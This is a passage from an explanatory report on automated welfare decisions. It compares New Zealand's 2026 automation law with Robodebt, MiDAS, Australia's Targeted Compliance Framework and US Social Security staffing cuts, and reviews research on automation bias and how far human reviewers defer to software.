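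The duty to publish has also had limits. In *Official Information Act request* (2025), a reply from October, Ministry of Social Development officials said the ministry's website listed two automated processes. Their impact statement from that February had described several more, including the Winter Energy Payment and the renewal of medical certificates. The difference may be because the standard applies to new uses, and some of these were older.

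In comments on an earlier bill, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) had asked for a review of the standard before the ministry widened its use of automation that July. In 2026 it supported the stronger safeguards but was still concerned about the breadth of the new general power. Officials had also considered requiring outside reviewers to check compliance with the standard, but dropped the idea because of cost and a shortage of people with the skills.

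### Two readings of the same figures

Louise Upston, the minister responsible, said in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the Act does not change the eligibility rules and that software will make only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. She said automation would give case managers more time with clients. The ministry tells claimants much the same in Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* and promises that a person will always carry out a review.

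Opponents doubted both the law's purpose and its limits. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, Menéndez March (2026), speaking for the Green Party, called the move "a deliberate choice" to make help harder to get. In 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*, Labour's Helen White complained that much of the problem description was blanked out in the published impact statement, making it hard to know what the bill was for. The ministry had withheld legal advice from the statement.

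CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) argues that a government cannot design a system to pay out less and also promise that it won't affect who gets paid. The two claims are less opposed than they look, because the rules on who qualifies can stay the same while fewer qualifying people receive the money, since some miss a deadline. The ministry's own forecast assumes more suspensions and cancellations. Before the ministry could say that the saving takes nothing from people who are still entitled, it would need to know how many of the people affected were.

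CCS Disability Action is less precise about the money. It says the Act is expected to produce savings, including about NZ$55m less in benefits over four years. That amount matches the extra NZ$54.5m in Budget 2026, which the ministry attributes to fewer people receiving Temporary Additional Support, a top-up for people who cannot meet essential costs. The organisation also says the ministry can change the standard whenever it likes. Parliament doesn't have to approve changes, but the Act now fixes the standard's topics and requires consultation.

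The initiative does not only replace officials with machines to save money; it also puts people back into some decisions. The ministry planned to remove automation from online reapplications for Temporary Additional Support, and from hardship grants for food and dental care, "to strengthen staff involvement". The extra saving may come largely from this change, either because staff find people who no longer qualify or because some people give up when they have to deal with an official. If so, the government paid for human review where it expected review to reduce spending, while an unanswered yearly reminder still leads to a suspension without human review.

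The critics have a stronger point about the Act's reach. The ministry describes its planned use of the power as "straightforward", but the Act does not limit the general power in that way. The standard covers machine learning as well as fixed rules. A future ministry could therefore approve a learned model without returning to Parliament, if it met the standard and the other conditions.

### Robodebt

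Several New Zealand politicians compared the Act with Robodebt, which Australia ran from 2015 to 2019 to try to recover overpaid benefits. Robodebt used fixed rules and simple division, with no learned model.

Centrelink, the benefits agency, based payments on what people earned each fortnight. The tax office's records usually showed only the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

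Dean, an invented worker, earns A$1,300 a fortnight in a warehouse for half the year, 13 fortnights. He then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$560 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, so he is entitled to the full A$560 each time.

The tax record shows A$16,900 for the year. Divided by 26, that is A$650 a fortnight, an amount Dean did not earn in any fortnight. At A$650, the benefit would have been A$285, so the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by A$275 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a claimed debt of A$3,575, though Dean owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits between jobs are unlikely to do so.

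Centrelink had matched tax data for years before Robodebt, and had sometimes used averages. But officials generally treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They chose which cases to pursue, asked the person about them and could require the employer to provide payslips. Robodebt moved most of that work to the claimant, who had to explain the difference online and find payslips that might be years old. If Dean couldn't find his, or never saw the letter, Centrelink used the average. Centrelink had handled around 20,000 of these cases a year by hand and planned about 783,000 for 2016–17. It didn't have the staff to obtain payslips on that scale.

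The government had already included the projected savings in its budget. Carney (2018), a legal scholar who had also decided welfare appeals, reports that the wider initiative that included Robodebt was projected to recover A$2.1bn. CCS Disability Action puts Robodebt's own projected saving at A$1.7bn. As in New Zealand, the figure for the whole package is easy to confuse with the figure for one measure in it.

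Lawyers in the social services department warned in late 2014 that raising debts from averaged income did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out the warning that it would need new legislation. Carney overturned Robodebt debts as a tribunal member in 2017. The department didn't appeal against such rulings, so no court tested the method, and the unpublished decisions changed nothing for other people. In his article, Carney argues that Centrelink had always been responsible for establishing a debt, even when someone could not easily provide records. A law firm also advised in a 2018 draft that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that they could not support a debt.

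In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. According to 1News, it also found that the scheme made victims feel like criminals and caused suicides. The commission concluded that the unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then. Booked savings give ministers a reason to continue such a scheme, and stopping Robodebt would have left a gap in the budget as well as requiring them to admit a mistake. The commission's evidence shows that officials and ministers worked under pressure to find savings, but this doesn't explain why they ignored legal advice, since other agencies find savings without doing so.

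When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76bn from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751m of it. The government refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112m in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475m to settle an appeal that relied on evidence from the Royal Commission.

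CCS Disability Action puts the total cost at about A$2.4bn and rising, which is close to the sum of the claimed debts and the two compensation payments. About A$1bn of this is money the government claimed but never collected. Refunds and compensation come to roughly A$1.3bn, including A$751m that the government had no right to take. Even counting only refunds and compensation, a scheme that ministers had booked as a large saving left the government worse off, before the costs of running the system, the inquiry and the lawyers.

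### How close the two cases are

Unlike Australia's ministers, New Zealand's took the important step of asking Parliament for the power. The ministry was already using software to suspend payments under officials' discretionary powers, and it sought clear authority for this. The authority is now clear, but Parliament spent only about a day on the bill and took no public submissions, so few outsiders tested the details before the law took effect.

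In its yearly reviews, New Zealand asks people whether their current details are right, and does not invent a past income for them or send them a debt. Separately, Budget 2026 moves all clients from yearly income assessments to weekly ones, which takes the system further from the kind of averaging that harmed Dean. A wrong suspension still leaves a household without money at once, whereas a false debt often reached people long after the payments in question. But a suspension is easier to reverse while the facts are recent, and a New Zealand official has the explicit power to do so.

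In both systems, software acts against a person who doesn't reply, an official becomes involved mainly if that person objects, and the budget already includes the expected savings. The automated cancellation of jobseekers' payments may therefore be a closer Australian parallel. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines it as a separate failure.

New Zealand has not had a disaster on Robodebt's scale, and the Act was only five months old at the start of December 2026. The ministry could telephone a few hundred people soon after the software suspends their payments to find out how many still qualify. The calls would cost little compared with NZ$84.2m a year. But if many did qualify, the ministry would have to pay them and tell the finance minister that part of the saving budgeted for 2028/29 does not exist.

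## Staff cuts around automated benefit systems

New Zealand's ministers openly chose to have software do work that officials could have done. An agency can also lose its reviewers without any such decision. The law still lets Marta speak to an official and appeal, and the website still lists a phone number, but the people who used to answer have left and the agency hasn't replaced them. The software refuses claims just as fast with fewer officials, so the departures mainly reduce the agency's ability to hear about mistakes and correct them.

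### What happens to the phone line

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people call Marta's agency each day and each official can handle 30 calls. Forty officials can take 1,200 calls, so most people get through quickly. If five leave, the other 35 can still take 1,050, though callers wait longer at busy times. If three more leave, the remaining 32 can take only 960, so 40 callers a day don't get through. After five working weeks, the backlog reaches 1,000, a full day's calls.

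A real phone queue stops growing because people hang up. Someone reporting a new address can try again next month, but Marta has a deadline for her appeal. If she gives up, the refusal stands and the agency never learns about the overdue wages. The agency's average wait may even look shorter if it counts only answered calls, because that leaves out people who hang up after an hour.

### US Social Security in 2025 and 2026

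The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits in the United States, had 57,384 employees in January 2025 and 49,880 a year later, a fall of 13% and the largest in one year on record. The counts come from *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank. *Social Security unraveling* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) puts the cut at more than 7,100 jobs and reports that the agency closed six of its ten regional offices. The losses included nearly 1,800 specialists who help people apply and nearly 1,300 staff who deal with visitors and callers. The agency hired fewer than 100 people in 2025.

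Social Security is a useful case for separating the effects of staff cuts from those of automation, because examiners and judges still decide disability claims. The new automation was mostly on the phone lines, where the agency expanded its use of AI to answer callers. The administration also made no formal change to who qualifies for disability benefits. So if people found benefits harder to get, automated denials were not the reason.

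By May 2025, callers to SSA's national number waited about an hour and 45 minutes, on hold or for a call back, and fewer than half ever reached a person. In July the agency moved 1,000 field office staff to the phones, which raised the number of agents by a quarter, and it later moved more. Callers then got through faster. SSA's inspector general credited the extra staff, helped by a newer phone platform adopted in 2024. This is fairly good evidence that staffing mattered, although the platform makes it impossible to say how much. The reassigned staff got only a few hours' training before taking calls.

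In January 2026 the agency moved about 800 people from processing claims and other requests to answering phones, so callers might get through sooner but learn that nobody had worked on their claims. Local offices already had more than 12 million pieces of unfinished work by December 2025, according to Washington Post reporting cited by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

Appeals slowed as well. SSA lost 13% of its disability appeals judges in a year, and the number of people waiting for a hearing rose by more than 73,000 to nearly 344,000 in February 2026. The Center says only that the staff losses appear to have contributed. *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) reports that the agency refused more claims at the first stage, which may have been another cause. More than a third of people refused at that stage appeal, so every 30,000 extra refusals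 would send at least 10,000 more people to a hearing. The agency can then truthfully report a shorter queue for first decisions while the queue for hearings grows.

For that study, Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 lawyers and other advocates at 32 organisations that help people claim disability benefits. The phone system sent callers to offices they hadn't dialled, where staff couldn't help them. Some offices turned away people without appointments, which were very hard to make by phone. Advocates had also lost the regional office contacts who used to fix errors when the ordinary process failed. One paralegal said, "I just have so many cases that are stuck in purgatory".

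The interviewers asked whether each problem was new, because Social Security was slow long before 2025. Its staff had already shrunk by about 7,300 over the previous decade. But they spoke only to advocates, who see the cases that go wrong, and they finished in September 2025, before the later staff moves. The study also did not compare Social Security with an agency that kept its staff, and it did not cover people without an advocate, who probably fared worse.

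Frank Bisignano, SSA's commissioner, has promised that greater efficiency will make up for part of the lost staff, and wants a "digital first" agency. SSA says its backlog of disability claims has shrunk and its phone service is faster. Moving services online has some merit, since a healthy retiree with a simple record may prefer a website to a waiting room, and each person who uses it frees an official to help someone else. Reporters have described a plan to add 1,000 employees in 2026, including at least 700 in customer service, though it isn't clear whether that counts replacements for people who leave.

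The public can't easily check the agency's account. In June 2025 SSA removed phone waits and claim processing times from its website. It has since restored some figures, but not how long callers wait on hold or for a call back. Bisignano often cites an "average speed of answer", but fuller figures he released once, under pressure from Congress, showed that callers in August 2025 waited more than an hour to reach an agent, far longer than that average. In September 2025 the agency also stopped publishing its detailed monthly data on hearings.

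The Urban Institute, a research centre, found that people filed 7% fewer disability claims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Longer phone waits and stricter appointment rules could have caused this, but so could immigrants' fear of visiting a federal office, which the advocates also described. If the missing applicants include people who qualify, appeal and override rates won't count them, because SSA never made a decision about them.

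### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether those already paid had committed fraud. It followed fixed rules rather than using machine learning. Bridge Michigan, a news site, reports that the software's makers designed it to run without human oversight.

MiDAS looked for conflicts between a claimant's account and other records, such as an employer's. It sent the claimant a questionnaire about the conflict and could treat a missing answer as grounds for a finding of fraud. For example, a roofer might report that he lost his job on a Friday while his employer records the following Monday. The different dates show that someone made a mistake, but fraud also requires that the roofer meant to deceive the agency. His failure to answer isn't evidence of that,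 since he may never have seen the questionnaire. An official could have phoned him or his employer to ask about the dates.

FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars. Bridge Michigan reports that the system wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, many of whom had to pay money back.

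The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in autumn 2015 that employees would start to double-check its fraud findings. Staff then went back through older cases, and by May 2017 they were working on about 28,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). They had reversed about 47.5% of the findings they had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest.

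That percentage isn't the system's error rate, because it leaves out every case that staff reviewed before 2017. The 28,000 cases also can't be everything MiDAS decided if it wrongly flagged 40,000 people. The reviewers worked for the agency that had made the accusations, and they had to judge what people had intended two to four years earlier from whatever papers remained. To measure the effect of automation, an agency would have to compare findings the software made alone with findings in which an employee took part, which a single rate for both doesn't allow. Still, an error rate anywhere near half would be indefensible for accusations of fraud.

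A staff shortage can't be the main explanation for these accusations, because the process never required an official to look at a case. An agency with twice as many employees would have sent the same letters. Staffing mattered more afterwards, when thousands of people needed someone to explain the charge and reopen the file. Having people check the findings didn't solve the problem of unclear explanations. In April 2016, months after promising the checks, the agency still needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, the state's auditor found. If Ray doesn't reply, a reviewer has only the same two dates that the software had.

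The rule about silence, the poor notices and the lack of review all operated at once in Michigan, so the case can't show how much harm each did. A later human check can be real and still come too late, as it did there. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and spent $20m in 2022 to settle a class action, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, when some of the accusations were nine years old.

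The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had a real reason to look for fraud. A later state audit found that it had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic. It then had to pursue people who had exploited the system. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) reports charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90m recovered. Those cases went through prosecutors, who have to prove intent. When the agency published that announcement in December 2023, it had chosen the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78m but was still using the old system.

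### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australian job seekers must do set tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, to keep their benefits. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework, whose software uses fixed rules, has governed what happens if they don't. A private employment company usually supervises the job seeker and records a demerit for each task missed without a valid reason. After five demerits and two checks on whether the person can manage the tasks, further failures bring the loss of one week's payment, then two weeks', then cancellation, in most cases at the eighth failure. A person whose payment is cancelled has to reapply and gets nothing for four weeks.

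In the penalty stage, an official at Services Australia, which pays the benefits, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure. The computer then cancelled the payment automatically. Until 2022 this matched the law, which said the government "must" cancel at that point.

In April 2022 Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on cancelling benefits. Officials then had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to a person's failure to meet a requirement, even when the person had no good excuse. The government gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. Neither the software nor the officials' procedure changed, so nobody made this decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that the cancellations were unlawful.

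The investigators traced the failure to assumptions inside the employment department. Its policy staff thought the lawyers knew the process was automated, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. When Services Australia read the draft, it said a meeting about the change was "critically important", but dropped the matter after the department replied that it wanted to keep existing practice. The two agencies had about a month to discuss a large bill. Later quality checks looked for decisions that broke the rules, and staff believed the automatic cancellations complied.

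Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused these cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the warning. It did not announce the pause publicly at the time. The Ombudsman thought the department had left job seekers, instead of itself, to bear the risk that it was wrong. As late as February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened people with a cancellation it could no longer make.

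The 985 unlawful decisions affected 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

The Ombudsman did not identify staff cuts as a cause, and money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The 985 cancellations were spread over 27 months, or about 36 a month, so spending half an hour on each would have added some 18 hours of work a month for the whole country. The officials were already in place, but they had no instruction to consider the person's circumstances and no screen that let them record a failure without cancelling the payment.

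The second report also gives some idea of how often the missing step would have changed the outcome. The department reviewed all 964 cases and set out to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, about two-thirds. The true share could be higher, since the department that made the error was reconstructing the cases from old records, and the Ombudsman found the process unfair because it made people find evidence from years before.

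Talking to people also changed results at an earlier stage. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that employment companies had reported for people in the penalty stage. After a discussion with the job seeker, it rejected 27% of them, often because the person had been ill or had confused the date or place. Staff could not have learned most of this from the companies' files, and the Ombudsman observed that outcomes depended heavily on how well people could explain themselves to a stranger.

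### When nobody answers

A separate fault affected far more people than the 964. When a job seeker's payment is on hold, the person has four weeks to make contact before the government may cancel it. From December 2020, the software counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which cut the time allowed by about two days. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments unlawfully between 2020 and 2024. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) gives both this estimate and the Ombudsman's much smaller figure.

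The department disputes how much harm this did. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* says that it contacted people up to four times before cancelling their payments, and that a large majority of those who didn't respond reported having a job three months later. This is a better answer than New Zealand's ministry has so far given about its own suspensions, because someone asked what happened to the people affected. But a person who found work in the third month may have been unable to pay rent in the first. The figure also doesn't justify cancelling payments to those who were still looking for work, and even a small minority of 310,000 people is a large number.

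In December 2025 the government set aside A$44m to repair the system, mostly for human decision-makers and partly for compensation. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, objected that the new officials would make no difference to people whose payments the employment companies suspend. Those companies and the software issue around 2.7 million suspension notices a year, while the officials would consider only the much rarer decisions to reduce or cancel payments. In the penalty stage a suspension starts before anyone has heard the person's reasons, so the 27% whose reported failures Services Australia later rejected had probably gone without money while they waited.

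On 26 October 2026, the department restarted cancellations for people who don't get back in touch, after correcting the dates and rewriting the notices. Simon Duggan, its secretary, has kept the penalties for repeated failures on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, he ties their return to safeguards that include human involvement in key parts of the decision, and expects this in the first quarter of 2027. Australia is therefore hiring the officials before these penalties resume, whereas Social Security let its officials go before the efficiency gains meant to replace them had arrived.

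## Too little time and too much deference

Extra officials, like those Australia is hiring, help only if they change some outcomes. In Poland's job centres, software using fixed rules scored each unemployed person's answers to a set of questions, and the score determined what help the centre could offer. Clerks kept their posts and had the legal power to correct the software's results, but they changed only about 0.6% of them.

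Psychologists use the term automation bias for the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, describe two errors it can produce. In an omission error, the system misses a problem and so does the person relying on it. In a commission error, the person follows the system despite evidence that it is wrong. Jonas would make an omission error if nothing on his screen mentioned Marta's overdue wages and he didn't look for an explanation. He would make a commission error if he had her payslip open and confirmed the refusal anyway.

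But an official may also confirm every automated decision because the job leaves no time to do anything else. If Jonas's problem is a quota, training him to distrust computers won't help.

### How far people defer to a machine

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if the person they picked had done well. A third chose unaided. Another third saw grades from a learned model that took gender and nationality into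 account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told people which kind of model they had.

The professionals made little use of either model. When the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's grades. The grades still affected who got chosen. Unaided professionals slightly favoured women, while those who saw the discriminatory model's grades favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap.

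The professionals rejected the discriminatory model's advice as often as the fair model's, so their many overrides didn't filter out the discrimination. Some overrides reflected their own preferences, which affected their choices as much with the AI as without it. A manager reading these override rates would therefore mistake them for a sign of vigorous review.

Gaudeul and colleagues build on experiments by the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so neither experiment showed automation bias. In the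 second, they followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor an effect of stereotypes. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

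This is good evidence that officials don't defer to a computer merely because it is a computer. It is weaker evidence that they check well, since people can also follow a human expert too readily. *'Just like I thought'* found that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system likewise followed advice that matched their intuition, and that explaining the advice didn't affect their trust in it. If Jonas already suspects that claimants hide earnings, a refusal based on a tax record will look right to him.

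The highest figure for deference comes from a 2025 University of Washington experiment with simulated AI hiring recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants had no recommendations in the first round, then neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. Without a biased recommendation, they chose each racial group about equally often. When the recommendations were biased, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) puts that figure in its title, but it is the top of the range, and the 528 participants were members of the public, not recruiters.

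Differences between the applicant pools probably explain the gap between 55% and 90%. Applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score, so people had grounds to disagree with the AI. The qualified candidates in the American experiment were equally good on paper, so participants could see no downside to following the AI. In many benefit cases, a reviewer whose screen shows little besides a recommendation may also see no reason to disagree.

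### What a displayed score does to judgement

People's estimates tend to stay near the first figure they see, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on oversight in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and note that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own.

In their 2019 experiment, Green and Chen measured how far a displayed score moves people. They gave 554 online participants short profiles of criminal defendants and asked how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Half of the participants also saw the estimate of a learned model. For each defendant, the researchers calculated the score's influence as

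I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average estimate of people who didn't see the score, t is the average of those who did, and r is the score itself. If people without the score say 30%, the score is 40% and people who see it say 36%, the influence is 6/10, or 0.6. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

The participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the model alone, though the model was mediocre. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, it would rank the first as riskier about two times in three. More confident participants tended to be less accurate, and participants' views of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised their estimates 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones.

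A risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran a larger experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made decisions about pretrial release or government home-improvement loans. The experiment separated participants' estimates of risk from the decisions they made at each level of estimated risk. For example, two people might both think an applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting, but the one who has seen a risk score rejects the loan, while the other considers the family's need and approves it. The score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and they gave out 8.3% less aid. In the pretrial cases, this change in how they weighed risk widened the racial gap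 in detention by 1.9%.

Giving caseworkers a more accurate fraud score could therefore make an agency's policy harsher, even though no rule had changed and nobody had voted for it. The caseworkers might not notice that their own decisions had changed.

### Rare errors and fading skill

Reviewers of a good system mostly see correct decisions, which makes the occasional wrong one harder to spot. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find target objects in cluttered images, much as airport baggage screeners do. When half of the images contained a target, the volunteers missed about 7% of targets. When 1 in 100 did, they missed about 30%, because they had learned not to expect a target and stopped searching sooner. A reviewer who has confirmed 200 correct refusals in a row is in a similar position, though the size of the effect may differ because comparing a tax record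 with a payslip isn't a visual search.

According to the contracting paradox, reviewers will also choose to make less effort as a system improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick applicants who were good at mathematics, and he knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international test of adult skills. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. He let the recruiters practise with feedback on the first 12 applications. The results below cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

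| Help | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| AI right in about 75% of cases | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| AI right in about 85% of cases | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| AI right in over 99% of cases | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference far too large to put down to chance. The evidence that they also decided better is thin. They were correct one percentage point more often, a gap that would turn up by chance about half the time. Their advantage was larger, and borderline statistically significant, on a ten-point score that also counted how confident they were.

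Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference. Dell'Acqua's instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers, so the wording may have caused some of the effect. Collins also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% without review, but scored 74% with a recruiter.

The table shows roughly how that happened. Out of 100 applications, recruiters overruled the better AI in 26. Since the number of correct decisions fell from 85 to about 74, about 8 of those overrides must have corrected an error, which is about half of the AI's 15 errors, and about 18 must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. (The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe, so these numbers are only approximate.) Even recruiters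 who knew their AI was almost never wrong overruled it 15% of the time.

Besides being willing to disagree with the AI, a reviewer needs the skill to tell which results to doubt. Recruiters with long experience accounted for most of the gain from the weaker AI, but they did worse than novices with the nearly perfect AI because they kept overruling it.

Automation may also wear that skill away. In 1983 the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less ready when it fails. Jonas has worked out claims by hand and knows what a payment of overdue wages looks like in a tax record. His successor may only ever have seen the finished result. Mitchell and colleagues collect recent signs of fading skill among people who use AI, but much of that evidence concerns writing, coding and study. The evidence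 on benefits staff comes largely from caseworkers' own reports, and nobody seems to have tested the same officials before and after several years with a system.

### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases its officials should act on. The ministry says the tool applies rules and does not learn from data. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool and objected in 2024 to how officials handled its recommendations to return people to their home countries. Officials could accept a recommendation by clicking a button, but had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons if they rejected it. The group feared that officials would accept recommendations without proper scrutiny because doing so was so much easier.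 The Home Office replied that a person remains responsible for each decision.

Under a daily target, an arrangement like this limits the number of overrides. Suppose Jonas has to finish 100 cases in a day of 450 minutes. He reads each file for three minutes, confirming takes no extra time, and each override takes another 12 minutes of writing. Reading takes 300 minutes, which leaves enough time for 12 overrides. If he spots 20 wrong refusals, he must either confirm eight that he knows are wrong or miss his target. As long as he meets the target, his override rate can't go above 12%, however often the software fails and even if he has no bias.

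Requiring officials to explain their overrides helps supervisors tell corrections from favours. Freedom to override without explanation would have helped the staff who steered Boston's public housing towards tenants they liked. But asking for reasons only when officials override the computer wrongly treats its answer as needing no defence.

A time target can have the same effect without any form to fill in. In 2024, for example, Nevada's employment department contracted with Google for a generative AI system to read the transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and draft rulings. The referee deciding each appeal would check every draft. The department expected the time needed to write a ruling to drop from several hours to as little as five minutes in some cases. Lawyers at Nevada Legal Services, a legal aid group, said the system could save that much time only if the review was cursory.

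An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read, so a referee with five minutes can read the draft but can't compare it with the record. The referee has usually heard the case in person, though, and may remember enough to notice a wrong fact if the draft arrives the same day. An error that gets through is hard to undo because, according to the lawyers, a Nevada court generally can't replace the referee's findings of fact with its own. If the model invents a statement by an employer and the referee signs the ruling, the invented statement may stand.

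### When reviewers do add accuracy

A software fault at a child abuse hotline in the United States provided a natural test of whether experienced staff notice wrong scores. Chouldechova (2022) studied the hotline's call workers, who decide which reports to investigate with the help of a learned model's risk score. The fault showed them wrong scores for some families, and the researchers could later compare these with the correct scores. After the tool was introduced, decisions moved closer to the model's assessments overall, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

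These workers had more information than Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who saw a few facts from a form that the AI had also used. The workers had heard the call or read a report of it, and could look up the family's history. Many had also done the job before the tool existed. A reviewer seems most likely to improve accuracy by bringing in information that the system never had, as Jonas could by asking Marta for her payslip. Collins instead recommends removing people from simple prediction tasks, and he may be right when the person and the machine see the same few facts.

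Judges have received similar help, with less effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports the first field trial of its kind, in which a judge saw a tool's risk scores and bail recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The tool uses a fixed formula, and seeing its output changed the judge's decisions little. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial of the same tool and concludes that the recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that following the tool alone would have done worse than the judge.

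Kentucky's judges went further and mostly disregarded their tool. From 2011 the state required judges to consult a risk assessment that recommended release without a money payment for 90% of defendants. *Disparate Interactions* reports that the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. Judges may face public blame when someone they release commits a crime, but they seldom do for detaining someone needlessly. Like the Polish clerks who feared their supervisors, the judges seem to have done what was safest for themselves.

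Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers discussing families. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If that holds elsewhere, a wrong mid-range score may do little harm, while a wrong extreme score will sway people. But these caseworkers discussed cases with colleagues, whereas a reviewer working alone with two minutes per case has nobody else to raise doubts.

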